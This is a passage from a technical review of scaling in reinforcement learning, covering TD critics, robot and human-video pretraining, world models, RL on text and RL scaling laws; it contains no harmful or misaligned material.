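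Replacing regression with HL-Gauss doesn't change the number that the target encodes, but it can change how much a bad target disturbs the network, so its benefits aren't clear evidence for the network explanation. When Farebrother and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, HL-Gauss degraded more slowly than regression. When they removed the randomness from the Atari games, the two did about equally well. Tolerance of noise is useful, but it differs from tolerance of the systematic bias that Park expects to accumulate over a long task.

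### Where the network repairs stand now

Many scaling studies now start from normalised residual critics, and researchers have turned to Transformers. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *TQL*, found that an ordinary Transformer critic got predictably worse as it grew on offline robot tasks. In one case, average success fell from 46% to 6%.

Dong and colleagues traced the failure of large critics to attention, the mechanism by which a Transformer decides how much each part of its input matters. In their critic, every number that describes the state or the action is a separate token, and each token spreads a total weight of 1 over all the tokens. The entropy of those weights, −Σ A log A, measures how evenly they are spread. With 40 tokens, it is 3.7 when all the weights are equal and 0.7 when two tokens split the weight equally. In large critics, the weights became concentrated on a few tokens.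 Dong and colleagues added a loss term that holds the entropy near a chosen level in every layer. Their largest network then performed up to 43% better than their smallest, while the earlier methods they compared got worse with size.

This is the cleanest recent evidence that the network is the obstacle, because the critic still trains on ordinary one-step TD targets with a squared loss. However, the 25 tasks include moving two or three cubes and solving Lights Out puzzles with 9 or 16 buttons, which are easier versions of the tasks on which Park, Frans and colleagues saw one-step TD learning fail.

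### What harms small networks

Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. They started from BRO and SimbaV2, which already scale well, and varied the critic's width, the batch size and the update-to-data ratio. The widths ranged from 256 to 2,048 units, with some runs at 4,096 to check predictions. During training they measured the TD error on steps from the replay buffer and on held-out steps.

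Wider critics had lower error on both training and held-out data. They showed no sign of the usual overfitting, in which a large model memorises its training data and does badly on new data. Larger batches lowered training error at every width, but at widths of 256 and 512 they left held-out error flat or raised it. Fu and colleagues call this harm to small networks TD-overfitting. Wider critics could use large batches safely. At eight updates per step, the best batch size differed about 40-fold between the smallest and largest critics.

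Their explanation is that in a small network, correcting the value of one state shifts the values of many others, and the target network copies those shifts into the next targets. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, which normally helps, but here it would fit the network more closely to poor targets.

To check whether the targets were to blame, they trained a second, passive critic to match the main critic's targets without influencing them. When the main critic was 512 units wide, the passive critic's held-out error was high at every width, and only slightly lower at 2,048 units than at smaller widths. When the main critic was 2,048 units wide, passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units matched its targets quite well. So poor targets caused most of the error, whichever network was fitted to them.

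This result supports the target explanation because a small critic does its damage by producing bad targets, and it supports the network explanation because a larger critic produces better ones. A larger critic doesn't always help, though. On one humanoid task, a width of 2,048 did worse than 1,024 when there were few updates per step.

The test has two weaknesses. The main critic also guides the agent's actions, so widening it may improve the data the agent collects as well as the targets. And TD error measures agreement with the targets, which can be wrong, as the combination lock showed. Fu and colleagues show that larger critics produce targets that are easier to match on new data, but not that those targets are accurate over thousands of steps.

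Other work also suggests that the obstacle is the information in the targets. Abraham and colleagues confirmed that larger batches either do not improve TD learning or make it worse. Their own method, which checks value estimates against the recorded trajectory, improved when they used longer trajectories to add data to each update. With network sizes held fixed, one-step TD learning solved none of five tasks, while n-step TD learning reached 38.4% at n = 4 and fell to 6.1% at n = 64. All these differences came from how the agent used the recorded rewards.

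Bootstrapping can still be the better choice. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes a model that estimates, at each moment, how likely a robot is to complete its task. The model tracked progress through the task substantially better when trained by TD bootstrapping than when trained directly on final outcomes. Final outcomes are noisy labels for the middle of an attempt, because a good start can end in failure by accident. However, the paper's theoretical argument concerns an ideal TD target, and Park argues that real targets are far from ideal.

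### A theory of how bootstrapped features form

In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that, in a simple setting, a network can learn something useful from targets that are mostly wrong. Their critics have two layers. The environment has H stages, and in the multi-stage result only the last stage gives a reward. The value of an action depends on the square of a d-dimensional observation's component along a hidden direction, so the critic has to discover that direction.

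Learning spreads backwards. The first update teaches the critic for the last stage. The second lets that critic, still inaccurate, teach the one before it, so the critic for stage h gets its first useful lesson at update H − h + 1. All the critics that supervision has reached go on improving together. After K updates, the optimisation error shrinks like

exp(−c · K / (H · d))

for some constant c, plus errors that come from limited data and width. The number of updates therefore has to grow roughly in proportion to H times d, which is not a prohibitive rate. Li and colleagues also compare a full update with one that changes only the output layer. The full update responds 2(d+1) times more strongly to the hidden signal, or 22 times when d is 10.

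The theorem's setting is favorable. Each stage has its own critic, so correcting a value at one stage can't directly cause the interference with other stages' values that Fu and colleagues blame. The agent also learns from uniformly random actions, which give it all the data it needs. And the choice of action matters less further from the end. By the paper's formula, the gap between a good and a bad action shrinks at least 96-fold with each stage back, so a mistake five stages before the end has almost no effect. On the combination lock, by contrast, the small gap at the start is decisive. The theorem shows that wrong targets can teach good features, but it gives little evidence that an agent can use them over a long task.

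### Comparing the studies

Wang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the obstacle is the training target, because they compared methods on the same benchmark. Deeper networks helped contrastive RL, while three TD methods gained nothing or got worse beyond four layers. Depth also helped goal-conditioned behavioural cloning on some robot-arm tasks. This method imitates the actions that led to a state and, like contrastive RL, doesn't bootstrap. The comparison covers only depth, and value networks trained by TD have gained more from width, as in BRO and SimBa.

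Deeper networks did little for contrastive RL trained offline. The fixed dataset is a more likely cause than the training targets or the network, because contrastive RL doesn't bootstrap and the same architecture scales well with depth online.

Larger networks alone, even at 591 million parameters, did not make one-step TD learning work on long tasks, while n-step returns helped with the networks unchanged. Both results support the view that the training target is the obstacle. Park, Frans and colleagues also tried Transformers, but Dong and colleagues have since shown that ordinary Transformer critics collapse as they grow, and nobody has reported whether controlling attention would help on the long tasks. It might, but imitation and contrastive RL also failed on several of them, so a better critic is unlikely to be enough.

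The two sides have mostly tested their explanations on different problems. The network explanation is best supported on standard control benchmarks, where larger networks performed worse until normalisation and a classification loss were added, and then performed better. Support for the target explanation is strongest on long tasks with a single reward at the end.

Some benchmarks may also be too easy to show the benefit of larger networks. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on Atari games with an image encoder whose random weights never changed. In three runs of Pong, only 5, 7 and 11 of the 64 units in the next layer stayed active, and the agents scored +14.1, +18.4 and +18.7 out of a possible 21. When Norton switched off the active units, the score fell to −21.

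Norton took the number of live units as a measure of a game's complexity, but withdrew that reading in November 2026. Subtracting the average screen from every image raised the number in Pong from 3–6 to 59–63, with the game and the encoder unchanged. The bright, static background had been killing the units. Even so, agents reached expert play with three to eight live units, and one scored +18.8 with three. Their networks were larger than these counts suggest, since each unit reads 3,136 inputs and another layer follows. The agents also used PPO rather than TD learning of action values, and took at least 8.9 times as many steps as an ordinary agent to reach an average score of zero. Still, if so few live units are enough, Pong can't show whether larger networks help. The same doubt applies to the plateau that Nauman and colleagues saw at 5 million parameters, since their agents were already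 near the best possible score on some of the benchmark's hardest tasks.

### An experiment that would decide the point

Wang and colleagues trained deep and shallow learners on one shared buffer, and the same design could test whether the obstacle is the network or the training target. One strong agent would fill a buffer with data from a long task. Many critics would then learn from that buffer to estimate the value of one fixed policy, so differences in exploration couldn't affect the result.

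The critics would range from about a million to several hundred million parameters, on versions of the task from 100 to 4,000 steps long. Some would bootstrap from their own estimates, and others from reference values that the researchers would compute beforehand by running the policy many times in the simulator. All would have normalised residual layers and a classification loss, so an outdated design could not explain a failure. The researchers would score each critic by its distance from the true values, not by its TD error. Park, Frans and colleagues came closest to this experiment with the combination lock, but that is a toy task.

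If even the critics with reference targets stay inaccurate as they grow, the network is still an obstacle. If those critics do well and the self-taught ones fall further behind as the task lengthens, whatever their size, the obstacle is the targets. The findings of Fu and colleagues suggest an intermediate case, in which a larger critic produces better targets and so handles longer tasks. The main question would then be how fast the required size grows with the horizon. Developers could probably train a critic with ten times the parameters for a task ten times longer, but if it needed a thousand times the parameters, they would do better to change the algorithm.

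## What could take the place of a pretraining corpus

Better networks and better targets don't remove the need for data, and RL has no data source quite like the web. Text suits language models because they act by writing tokens, so every web page is a demonstration with all its actions included. A video of somebody folding a shirt shows how the hands moved, but not the motor commands that would make a robot do the same. The web is also broad, because people wrote it for their own purposes on thousands of subjects. A billion scripted transitions from one simulated task can't replace that breadth, because they still cover only that task.

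Researchers are trying substitutes that differ in how much of the world they cover, whether they include actions, how many resources each sample takes to produce, and whether an agent can still learn from the samples once it has improved.

### Recordings of people and robots

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the recorded action from what the actor saw, so it is close to next-token prediction. Two projects from 2022 made it look scalable. Reed and colleagues trained Gato, which *The Curse of Precision* (2026) describes as an attempt at a single agent for hundreds of tasks. In Video PreTraining, Baker and colleagues trained a model to play Minecraft mostly from online videos, which show the screen but not which keys the player pressed. According to *Pixels to Play* (2025), the team first trained an inverse dynamics model on a smaller set of labelled play to infer actions from the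 frames, then used it to label the online videos.

Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, measured how far this goes with more data. They recorded 8,300 hours of skilled play in many 3D games, about 600 million frames with the keys and mouse movements attached, and trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on fractions of it. Their loss is the perplexity of the keyboard predictions, which can't go below 1. For the largest model, with D training frames, they fitted

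L(D) = 1.111 + (17 / D)^0.234

This gives a loss of 1.146 for 30 million frames and 1.129 for 500 million. Ten times the data removes about 42% of the loss above the floor, but the floor makes up nearly all of the loss.

The loss is so low partly because players hold the same keys from one frame to the next, so a policy can predict well by copying its previous action and ignoring the screen. Yue and colleagues call this causal confusion. A driver who learned from recordings might similarly brake whenever the brake light is on. To measure the problem, Yue and colleagues swapped about half the frames for frames from other scenes in the same game and recorded how much the predictions changed. Models that were larger or trained on more data relied more on the images, except at the smallest dataset size. Improvements in play were less clear. Increasing the model from 150 million to 1.2 billion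 parameters cut the average lap time in a test game from 41.1 to 36.8 seconds. In a shooting game, it raised the average score from 25.3 to 26.6, a difference well within the spread between runs.

*NitroGen* (2026) describes a larger collection, with 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. MineDojo, the project behind it, extracted the actions from public videos in which players display their controller inputs on screen. Coverage is uneven, and only 15 games have more than 1,000 hours each.

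Robot data costs more because somebody usually has to steer the robot. Xiaomi's collectors instead used handheld grippers with cameras, and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports more than 100,000 hours of such recordings. In a scaling test, the team pretrained a 5-billion-parameter model on up to 20,000 hours, fine-tuned it on robot data, and tested it on four household chores in unfamiliar rooms. The model succeeded 26% of the time with no action pretraining, 53% with an eighth of the hours and 75% with all of them. The last doubling of the data added 6 points, and doubling the model to 10 billion parameters added 4 points.

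Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* declared in November 2025 that robotics was no longer limited by data. The company then had 270,000 hours of data and was adding 10,000 a week, and it has since reported half a million. Its 1-billion-parameter models stopped benefiting from extra data early, while its models with 6 and 7 billion parameters kept improving. The company also found that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than the volume.

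Video from wearable cameras is cheaper still. *EgoScale* (2026) found that robot performance rose steadily as human data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. *HumanScale* (2026) used up to 5,000 hours and fitted a straight line to the fall in action-prediction loss against the logarithm of the hours. Ma, Li and colleagues (*Open-HumanWAM*, 2026) extended the range to 50,000 hours and measured whether a simulated robot completed its tasks. They pretrained a model on the human video, fine-tuned it on 50 robot demonstrations for each of 50 tasks, and tested it in the familiar setting and in changed ones.

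In the familiar setting, extra hours of human video made almost no difference, and success stayed between 87% and 89%. With new backgrounds, success was 29.2% without human video, 49.1% with 100 hours of it, and 73.2% with 50,000. With clutter and changed lighting as well, the figures were 7.7%, 21.5%, and 42.9%. So the human video supplied experience of many different scenes, which the robot demonstrations lacked.

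Several other groups have measured how success changes with hours of data. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) and *UniWAM* (2026) mainly used robot data, while *LAPT-Scale* (2026) used human video. Dyna Robotics used the most data, a million hours of human video. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, from the robotics newsletter topicqueue, gives Dyna's average success over 14 tasks at each scale. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in data.

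| Study | Hours of data | Success | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LAPT-Scale* | 1,000 to 5,000 | 63% to 85% | 31 |
| *UniWAM* | 250 to 5,000 | 35% to 67% | 25 |
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* | 2,500 to 20,000 | 53% to 75% | 24 |
| *GE-Act 2.0* | 300 to 30,000 | 17% to 44% | 14 |
| Dyna Robotics, from topicqueue | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | 20% to 53% | 11 |
| Ma and colleagues, changed scenes | 100 to 50,000 | 22% to 43% | 8 |

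The tests differ in difficulty, and *GE-Act 2.0* didn't hold training compute constant, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the three studies with the widest ranges found the smallest gains per tenfold increase. At 8 points per tenfold increase, Ma and colleagues would need more than two billion hours to reach 80% in changed scenes. They instead reached 84.6% on the benchmark's version of this test with a model that also pretrained on robot data and took a picture of the desired result as input.

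The diversity of the data matters as well as the number of hours. Ma and colleagues built two series of datasets that both ended in the same 5,000 hours. In the first, the number of tasks and scenes grew with the hours, from 62 tasks at 100 hours to 2,288. In the second, even the 100-hour set covered all 2,288 tasks. The first series had the steeper curve, and the team concludes that developers should scale diversity and hours together. But both series end with the same data, so the first is steeper because it starts lower, by roughly 8 points at 100 hours on new backgrounds. The more useful lesson is that 100 hours of varied data work better than 100 hours of narrow data.

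### Where the actions come from

Ma and colleagues also tested whether video alone is enough. They pretrained on 1,000 hours of it, predicting either future frames only or also hand movements estimated by tracking software. With video alone, success on new backgrounds stayed near 13% however long they trained. With movement labels for half of the video, it rose from 30% to 40% over the same training period. *A Million Hours of Human Video* reports that Dyna Robotics (2026) also used labels, tracking hands in 3D and deriving approximate actions from wrist poses and grasps, although the company describes its model as learning from video alone. Its results on a million hours therefore support a scaling law for labelled video. According to topicqueue, the company's headline improvement from 20% to 80–90% also comes from a single manufacturing task.

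Latent actions avoid the need for hand tracking. One network looks at successive frames and writes a short code, and another has to predict the later frame from the earlier one and the code, so the code has to describe what changed. A policy can learn to predict these codes from unlabelled video, and *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) describes how to use a small labelled set to translate them into physical commands. *LAPT-Scale* is the best evidence that this scales, though only over a fivefold range. The code may also describe changes the person didn't cause, such as someone else walking past.

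All these curves measure imitation, which limits them as a foundation for RL. *LDA-1B* (2026) points out that cloning can only learn from good demonstrations, so developers discard or barely use much of what they record. Its method also learns how the world responds to actions, and gained 10% by including low-quality recordings. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* applies offline RL to the latent actions to learn better behaviour than was recorded. Generalist AI noticed that the data mixtures with the lowest prediction error weren't always the best preparation for RL. Mixtures that left the model with several ways of doing a task had higher error but could help RL later.

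A policy trained by imitation also drifts into situations that no skilled person would have recorded. To address this, Yue and colleagues let the policy play until it got stuck, had a person take over, and trained on the person's actions. These corrections made up less than 1% of their data. They depend on the current policy's mistakes, so a better policy needs new corrections.

### Pretraining without rewards

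Recorded experience can teach more than imitation. A behavioural foundation model learns from it, without any rewards, where many different ways of behaving would lead. A user can then give the model a reward and immediately get a policy for it. The main idea is the successor measure, which *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) defines for a policy π and a set of states X as

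M(s, a, X) = Σ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ₊₁ is in X, after taking a in s and then following π)

This is the discounted time the agent will spend in X. The value of an action under any reward r is then

Q(s, a) = Σ r(s′) · M(s, a, s′), summed over all states s′

With γ = 0.9, the discounted time adds up to 10 units. Suppose a robot that takes a certain action will spend 6 of those units in the kitchen and 4 in the hall. If the reward is 1 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, the action is worth 6. If the owner changes the reward to 1 in the hall and −1 in the kitchen, the action is worth −2, which can be calculated without retraining the value function.

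The best policy usually changes with the reward, so the model has to learn many policies at once. In the forward-backward method, as *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) presents it, one network turns a state and an action into a list of numbers F, and another turns a future state into a list B of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results approximates M, relative to how common the future state is in the data. A third list, z, describes the task. During pretraining the learner draws z at random and trains a policy for each one. Afterwards, the user scores a sample of recorded states with the new reward, and the model computes

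z = average of B(s) · r(s), and Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z

To have the model reach a goal state, the user assigns a reward only at that state, which makes z point in the same direction as the state's B vector.

Like forward-backward models, contrastive RL's critic estimates much the same quantity, but it does so for the policies that gathered its data and learns from futures that actually occurred. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that forward-backward models use the Bellman equation because they need the futures of policies nobody has run. They therefore bootstrap even though they are self-supervised, so Park's argument about long tasks probably applies to them.

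There are also limits on what a user can ask. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares* notes that the model can recover a reward exactly if it is a weighted sum of the features learned in pretraining, but loses any part of the reward outside those features. *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025) notes that the standard method also assumes the agent sees the full state. A robot with a camera sees only part of it. The claim that the model can solve any task applies only within a single environment, whereas a language model's corpus covers many.

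*Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found that a simpler objective, predicting the next state in the network's own representation, did about as well. The network could make prediction trivial by giving nearly every state the same representation, so the method adds a penalty that keeps the features distinct. The result is encouraging because simple prediction objectives have scaled elsewhere. But this line of work has mostly compared objectives, and it doesn't yet seem to have measured how performance changes with the amount of data, as work on robot imitation has.

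### Simulators on graphics processors

Simulated experience is the easiest substitute to produce in large amounts. At the speed of the JaxGCRL benchmark, one processor could generate in about ten hours as many frames as there are in Yue and colleagues' 8,300 hours of play. Researchers have trained an agent on 135 billion frames of the simulated game Craftax. A simulator also records every action exactly, computes the reward, and generates new data from the current policy as training proceeds.

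Somebody has to build each task, though. RoboCasa365, one of the larger simulated robot benchmarks, has 365 kitchen tasks, more than 2,500 generated kitchens and 3,200 objects. Gen-HumanEgo, one of the smaller sources of human video that Ma and colleagues used, covers more than 10,000 tasks in about 1,800 hours. Generating more kitchens varies the looks and layout but doesn't add tasks. When Xiaomi's model came out, it had the best results on RoboCasa365, with 80% on simple tasks and 32% on multi-step combinations it hadn't seen in training.

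Developers can also vary the robot's body. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) generated about 1,000 simulated bodies, including humanoids and robots with four and six legs, and trained a single policy on all of them. The policy controlled real robots without further training, even after the team changed their joint limits. This is good evidence that a program can generate useful diversity, but it only covers how a robot moves, not the range of jobs it can do.

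A simulator's physics can also be wrong. topicqueue summarises a test called GAUGE, which compared three simulators (Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton) with measured movements in 14 families of tasks. None was accurate on all of them. The largest errors came in sudden impacts, fast-moving cloth and soft objects that change shape, all of which matter for household work. More compute allows more training steps in the same slightly inaccurate simulation, and a policy trained there for long enough may learn to depend on the errors.

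### Learned world models

A world model is a learned model of an environment. An agent can practise inside the model, as MAC did. In principle, this combines the breadth of video with the unlimited practice that a simulator allows. The model can also learn from recordings of clumsy behaviour, because a dropped cup is as informative about gravity as a well-placed one.

Prediction itself scales well. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) fitted scaling laws to small video models and extrapolated them to a 9-billion-parameter model, eight times larger than any used in the fit. The larger model's loss was within 3.6% of the forecast. Repeated passes over the same 5,500 hours worked about as well as new data, perhaps because the training method adds different random noise to each clip every time. *DreamDojo* (2026) trained a robot world model on 44,000 hours of human video, using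 latent actions in place of the missing action labels. The model then needed only a small amount of robot data for its predictions to respond precisely to a robot's commands.

There is less evidence that an agent can improve by practising inside such a model. MAC improved this way on the eight-cube task but not in the humanoid maze. GAUGE also tested six video generators, which could produce movements of roughly the right form but got accelerations, transfers of momentum and the timing of swings wrong.

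Scores can also depend heavily on how the test is set up. topicqueue describes an independent rebuild of LeWorldModel, a system often cited as evidence that world models are ready for planning. One trained copy scored 84% under one of the published test settings and 14% under another. When the tester built the goals differently, it scored 8%. A falling prediction loss is therefore weak evidence that an agent can use the model.

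A world model is also most reliable in situations similar to those in its recordings. As the policy improves, it tries things that nobody recorded, and the model predicts their results less accurately. Developers would then have to collect more real experience with the new policy, and whether world models can replace a corpus probably depends on how much they need.

### Turning text into RL problems

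Perhaps RL can use the same text that language models are pretrained on. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) call their version of this idea Reinforcement Pre-Training. They illustrate it by redrawing LeCun's cake, in which RL was only the cherry on top, with cherries throughout.

The model reads a passage up to some point, writes its reasoning, and then predicts what comes next. It gets a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends where a token ends, and 0 otherwise. The model makes eight attempts at each position, and a policy-gradient update makes the successful ones more likely. Since many tokens are easy to predict, a small model first picks the positions where its predictions are uncertain, and training uses only those.

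Dong and colleagues started from a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned well. On held-out mathematical text, its ordinary next-token predictions were right 41.6% of the time at moderately uncertain positions and 20.4% at the hardest. When the model was asked to reason before predicting, it was right only 3.3% and 1.4% of the time. The new training raised those figures to 45.1% and 23.8%. This means much of the training went into teaching the model how to do the task at all.

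The gains on other tests were small. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. On 200 mathematics questions, the new model scored 56.3% against 51.2%, a difference of about ten questions. Dong and colleagues write that the new model beat a 32-billion-parameter model by 7 points on one test and 22 on another, but their table gives gaps of about 2 and 15. The 7 and 22 are its leads over the original 14-billion-parameter model. In both comparisons the other model had to answer without reasoning first, which accounts for much of the gap.

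Li, Li and colleagues at Tencent use longer targets in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025). Their model predicts the next sentence, or a missing sentence from the text on both sides of it. A second language model judges whether the prediction means the same as the start of the real text. At first the judge accepted only a match to the next sentence, which penalised models that correctly predicted several sentences at once. Accepting a match to the start of the continuation, whatever its length, made training more stable and improved the results.

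They applied this to three small models after a short stage of instruction training. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 39.4% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The table shows this model's results on two years of AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, with one attempt per problem.

| Training after the instruction stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
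|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| RL on text | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| RL on problems with checkable answers | 27.6% | 27.7% |
| RL on text, then on checkable problems | 29.9% | 29.0% |

RL on text did nearly as well as RL on problems with known answers, even though it needs no answer key. But the training text included selected question-and-answer material for mathematics as well as web text, so the result may not be due to ordinary prose alone. Combining the two methods added a gain of less than one problem on the AIME, which has 30 problems each year.

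The compute required is a serious obstacle. Ordinary pretraining gets one target for every token it processes. Reinforcement Pre-Training generates up to 64,000 tokens for a single target, from eight attempts of up to 8,000 tokens each. Li and colleagues allow slightly more, which for a 25-token sentence is up to about 2,600 generated tokens per token of text, and the judge needs further compute. Each attempt yields at most one bit of information, often less than reading the correct token would give. The method is worthwhile only if the reasoning the model learns is useful elsewhere.

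Both teams report that results improve smoothly with compute. For Reinforcement Pre-Training, the curve is fitted to six checkpoints taken between 100 and 1,200 training steps, using a formula with three adjustable constants, so a close fit is unsurprising. The checkpoints all come from one model, whereas a language-model scaling law compares many separately trained models, so the curve can't show what a larger model or corpus would do. The training text was only 4,428 competition problems with their solutions, so the idea of using the whole web is still mostly untested.

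### Tasks with answers that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can skip the prediction exercise and reward the model directly for a correct answer or a passed test. The agent supplies its own actions and checking the result takes little compute, but problems are scarce. Li and colleagues put the training corpora of language models at trillions of tokens. If each problem and its solution took 1,000 tokens, OmniMATH, the source of those 4,428 problems, would come to about 4 million tokens, and a trillion-token corpus would be more than 200,000 times larger.

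A model can attempt the same problem many times and learn something new from each attempt. But repetition becomes less useful as the model improves, because grading an attempt provides little information once the model nearly always passes. Dong and colleagues ran 15 passes over 256 checkable questions, and the original model's score rose by only 1.5 points, even though they had used a larger model to select challenging questions. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of harder problems, and the right difficulty depends on the current model.

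Generating problems automatically could help, and AlphaProof is the best precedent. It trained on about 80 million formal problem statements, which a model translated from about a million problems in ordinary language. But it relied on a proof checker that can judge any proof in its formal language. Outside mathematics and code, developers may have to rely on learned rewards instead. RynnValue, another system that topicqueue describes, trained a reward model on 7,000 hours of robot recordings by having it predict how much time remained before the task was finished. The timestamps provide that label automatically, and the robots' success rate rose from 52.5% to 72.5% in online training. Learned rewards of this kind are much easier to scale than hand-written checks, but they are also easier for a policy to exploit.

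### How the candidates compare with text

| Source | Coverage | Actions | Cost per sample | Use as the policy improves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | Thousands of subjects | In the text itself | Very low | Falls as the model learns to predict it |
| Recorded behaviour | Wide for video, narrower for robots | Recorded or estimated | Low for video, high for robots | Falls near human skill, apart from new corrections |
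| Reward-free pretraining | One environment | Recorded | Same as the recordings | Can serve new goals within the data |
| Simulators | Few tasks, many variations | Exact | Very low | New data from every policy |
| World models | As wide as the video | Recorded or latent | Cheap video, plus compute for each prediction | Errors grow away from the recordings |
| Text as RL problems | As wide as the text | The model's own | Up to about 65,000 generated tokens per target | Falls as fewer passages are hard |
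| Checkable tasks | Mostly mathematics and code | The model's own | At least one full attempt | Falls once the model solves them |

No source in the table matches text in every column, and strength in one column often comes with weakness in another. For example, the sources that keep providing fresh data as the policy improves require people to build the tasks. Combining sources looks more promising than relying on any single one, and the robot results suggest the same. When Ma and colleagues added 45,900 hours of human video to 14,600 hours of robot data, success without fine-tuning on 20 real tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5%. In *UniWAM*, human video began to help only once there were 1,000 hours of training data, so the right mixture probably depends on scale.

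### What would count as success

Language-model developers could use small models to forecast a large model's loss, and the large model then turned out to be better at tasks nobody had chosen in advance. The driving model's loss could also be forecast. Robot pretraining has come closest to matching both results, because *EgoScale* found that prediction loss on human recordings tracked the performance of real robots. However, most of the robot labs chose and scored their own tests. Outsiders could check part of Dyna's result, since 27 of the 39 tasks it used for testing without robot data come from a public dataset.

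For RL, the more important question is whether a larger corpus reduces the number of rewarded attempts a model needs to learn a task. Bansal and colleagues studied this question in language models, and robotics researchers could do the same. They would pretrain separate models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of recordings, then give each the same number of rewarded attempts at long tasks that don't appear in the recordings. For comparison, they would spend the same money on extra demonstrations. If the recordings work as text does, the number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate should fall steadily as the corpus grows, and results from the smaller models should predict the result for the largest. The researchers would need to include tasks on which the small models never succeed, because in Dyna's tests the success rate for turning a key in a lockbox stayed at 0% up to 100,000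 hours and reached 90% at a million.

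## Whether gains from scaling reinforcement learning can be predicted

Robotics labs can plot prediction loss against hours of recordings and extend the line. Developers of agents that learn from rewards can't do the same with return, the natural measure of performance, because it can stall or jump for reasons that have little to do with how much the agent has learned. Researchers who wanted scaling laws for RL therefore had to find a different measure.

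### The trouble with return

*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) illustrates the problem with StarPilot, a simple shooting game. The agent gets 1 point for each enemy it destroys and a bonus of 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging. An agent with that skill needs only a little more to average 15 or 20, presumably because it now often survives long enough to collect the bonus. The scoring rules therefore make the learning curve slow in some stretches and steep in others, so a straight line through its early part is a bad forecast of the rest.

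Language-model researchers also have laws that don't depend on the value of the loss, such as the rule for the best network size at a given compute budget. Hilton and colleagues looked for the same kind of rule in RL, and they got around the uneven returns by measuring performance in compute. They defined an agent's intrinsic performance as the least compute that a network of any size in the family needs to reach the same return. If an average return of 10 points takes at least 3 units of compute to reach, and 20 points takes at least 4, agents with those returns score 3 and 4.

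The best agent at each budget then scores exactly that budget, by definition, so the best line holds no information. The information is in how far other runs fall below it. Across three simple video games, a one-against-one version of Dota 2 and a toy task of labelling handwritten digits, Hilton and colleagues found that intrinsic performance I followed

I^(−β) = (N_c / N)^α_N + (E_c / E)^α_E

where N is the network's size, E is the number of environment steps, and the other letters are fitted constants. The form is nearly the same as in the 2020 language-model laws. When experience is plentiful, the network limits performance, and the reverse. It follows that the best network size grows as a power of compute:

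N ∝ C^(1 / (1 + α_N/α_E))

The exponent was between 0.40 and 0.65 for the video games, between 0.66 and 0.80 for the digits, and around 0.76 for Dota 2. With an exponent of 0.76, a developer with ten times the compute would make the network 5.8 times as large and gather only 1.7 times as much experience.

Those high values resemble the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues found for language, and they may have the same flaw. Hilton and colleagues used snapshots from one training run to represent smaller budgets, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues trained separately for each budget. Hilton and colleagues acknowledged this and thought careful measurement might give about 0.5 everywhere.

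Hilton and colleagues were more confident that the constant in front of the power law differs greatly between tasks. To use compute efficiently, a Dota 2 network needs about 2,000 times as much training as a network of the same size on the digit task. The gap between images and language is about a factor of 20. For a given compute budget, the best RL network was smaller than the best language or image model, except on the digit task. This suggests another reason, besides instability, why RL networks stayed small.

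They suspected that the horizon explains much of the difference. In the digit task they could set it artificially, by making the learner credit each reward to more of the actions before it. Their theory predicted that the noise in a policy gradient, and therefore the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy, grows linearly with the horizon h. The steps needed for 99% accuracy did grow roughly linearly for horizons up to 256, though the fit was worse for short horizons and large networks. Longer horizons mostly increased the amount of training needed without changing the exponent. This effect is milder than the accumulating bias that Park describes for TD learning. However, the agent's actions don't affect which digits it sees, so the task needs no exploration.

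Developers can use intrinsic performance to decide how to divide a compute budget, but not to predict what return a larger budget will produce. Intrinsic performance is the least compute needed to reach a given return, so it cannot be measured for a return that no run has reached.

### Elo ratings

Board games offered a better yardstick because players can compete against each other. The Elo system gives every player a rating r, and the expected score of player i against player j is

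1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

An Elo lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of 91%. If ratings rise by c points for every tenfold increase in compute, a player's strength, measured in odds, follows a power law in compute with exponent c/400.

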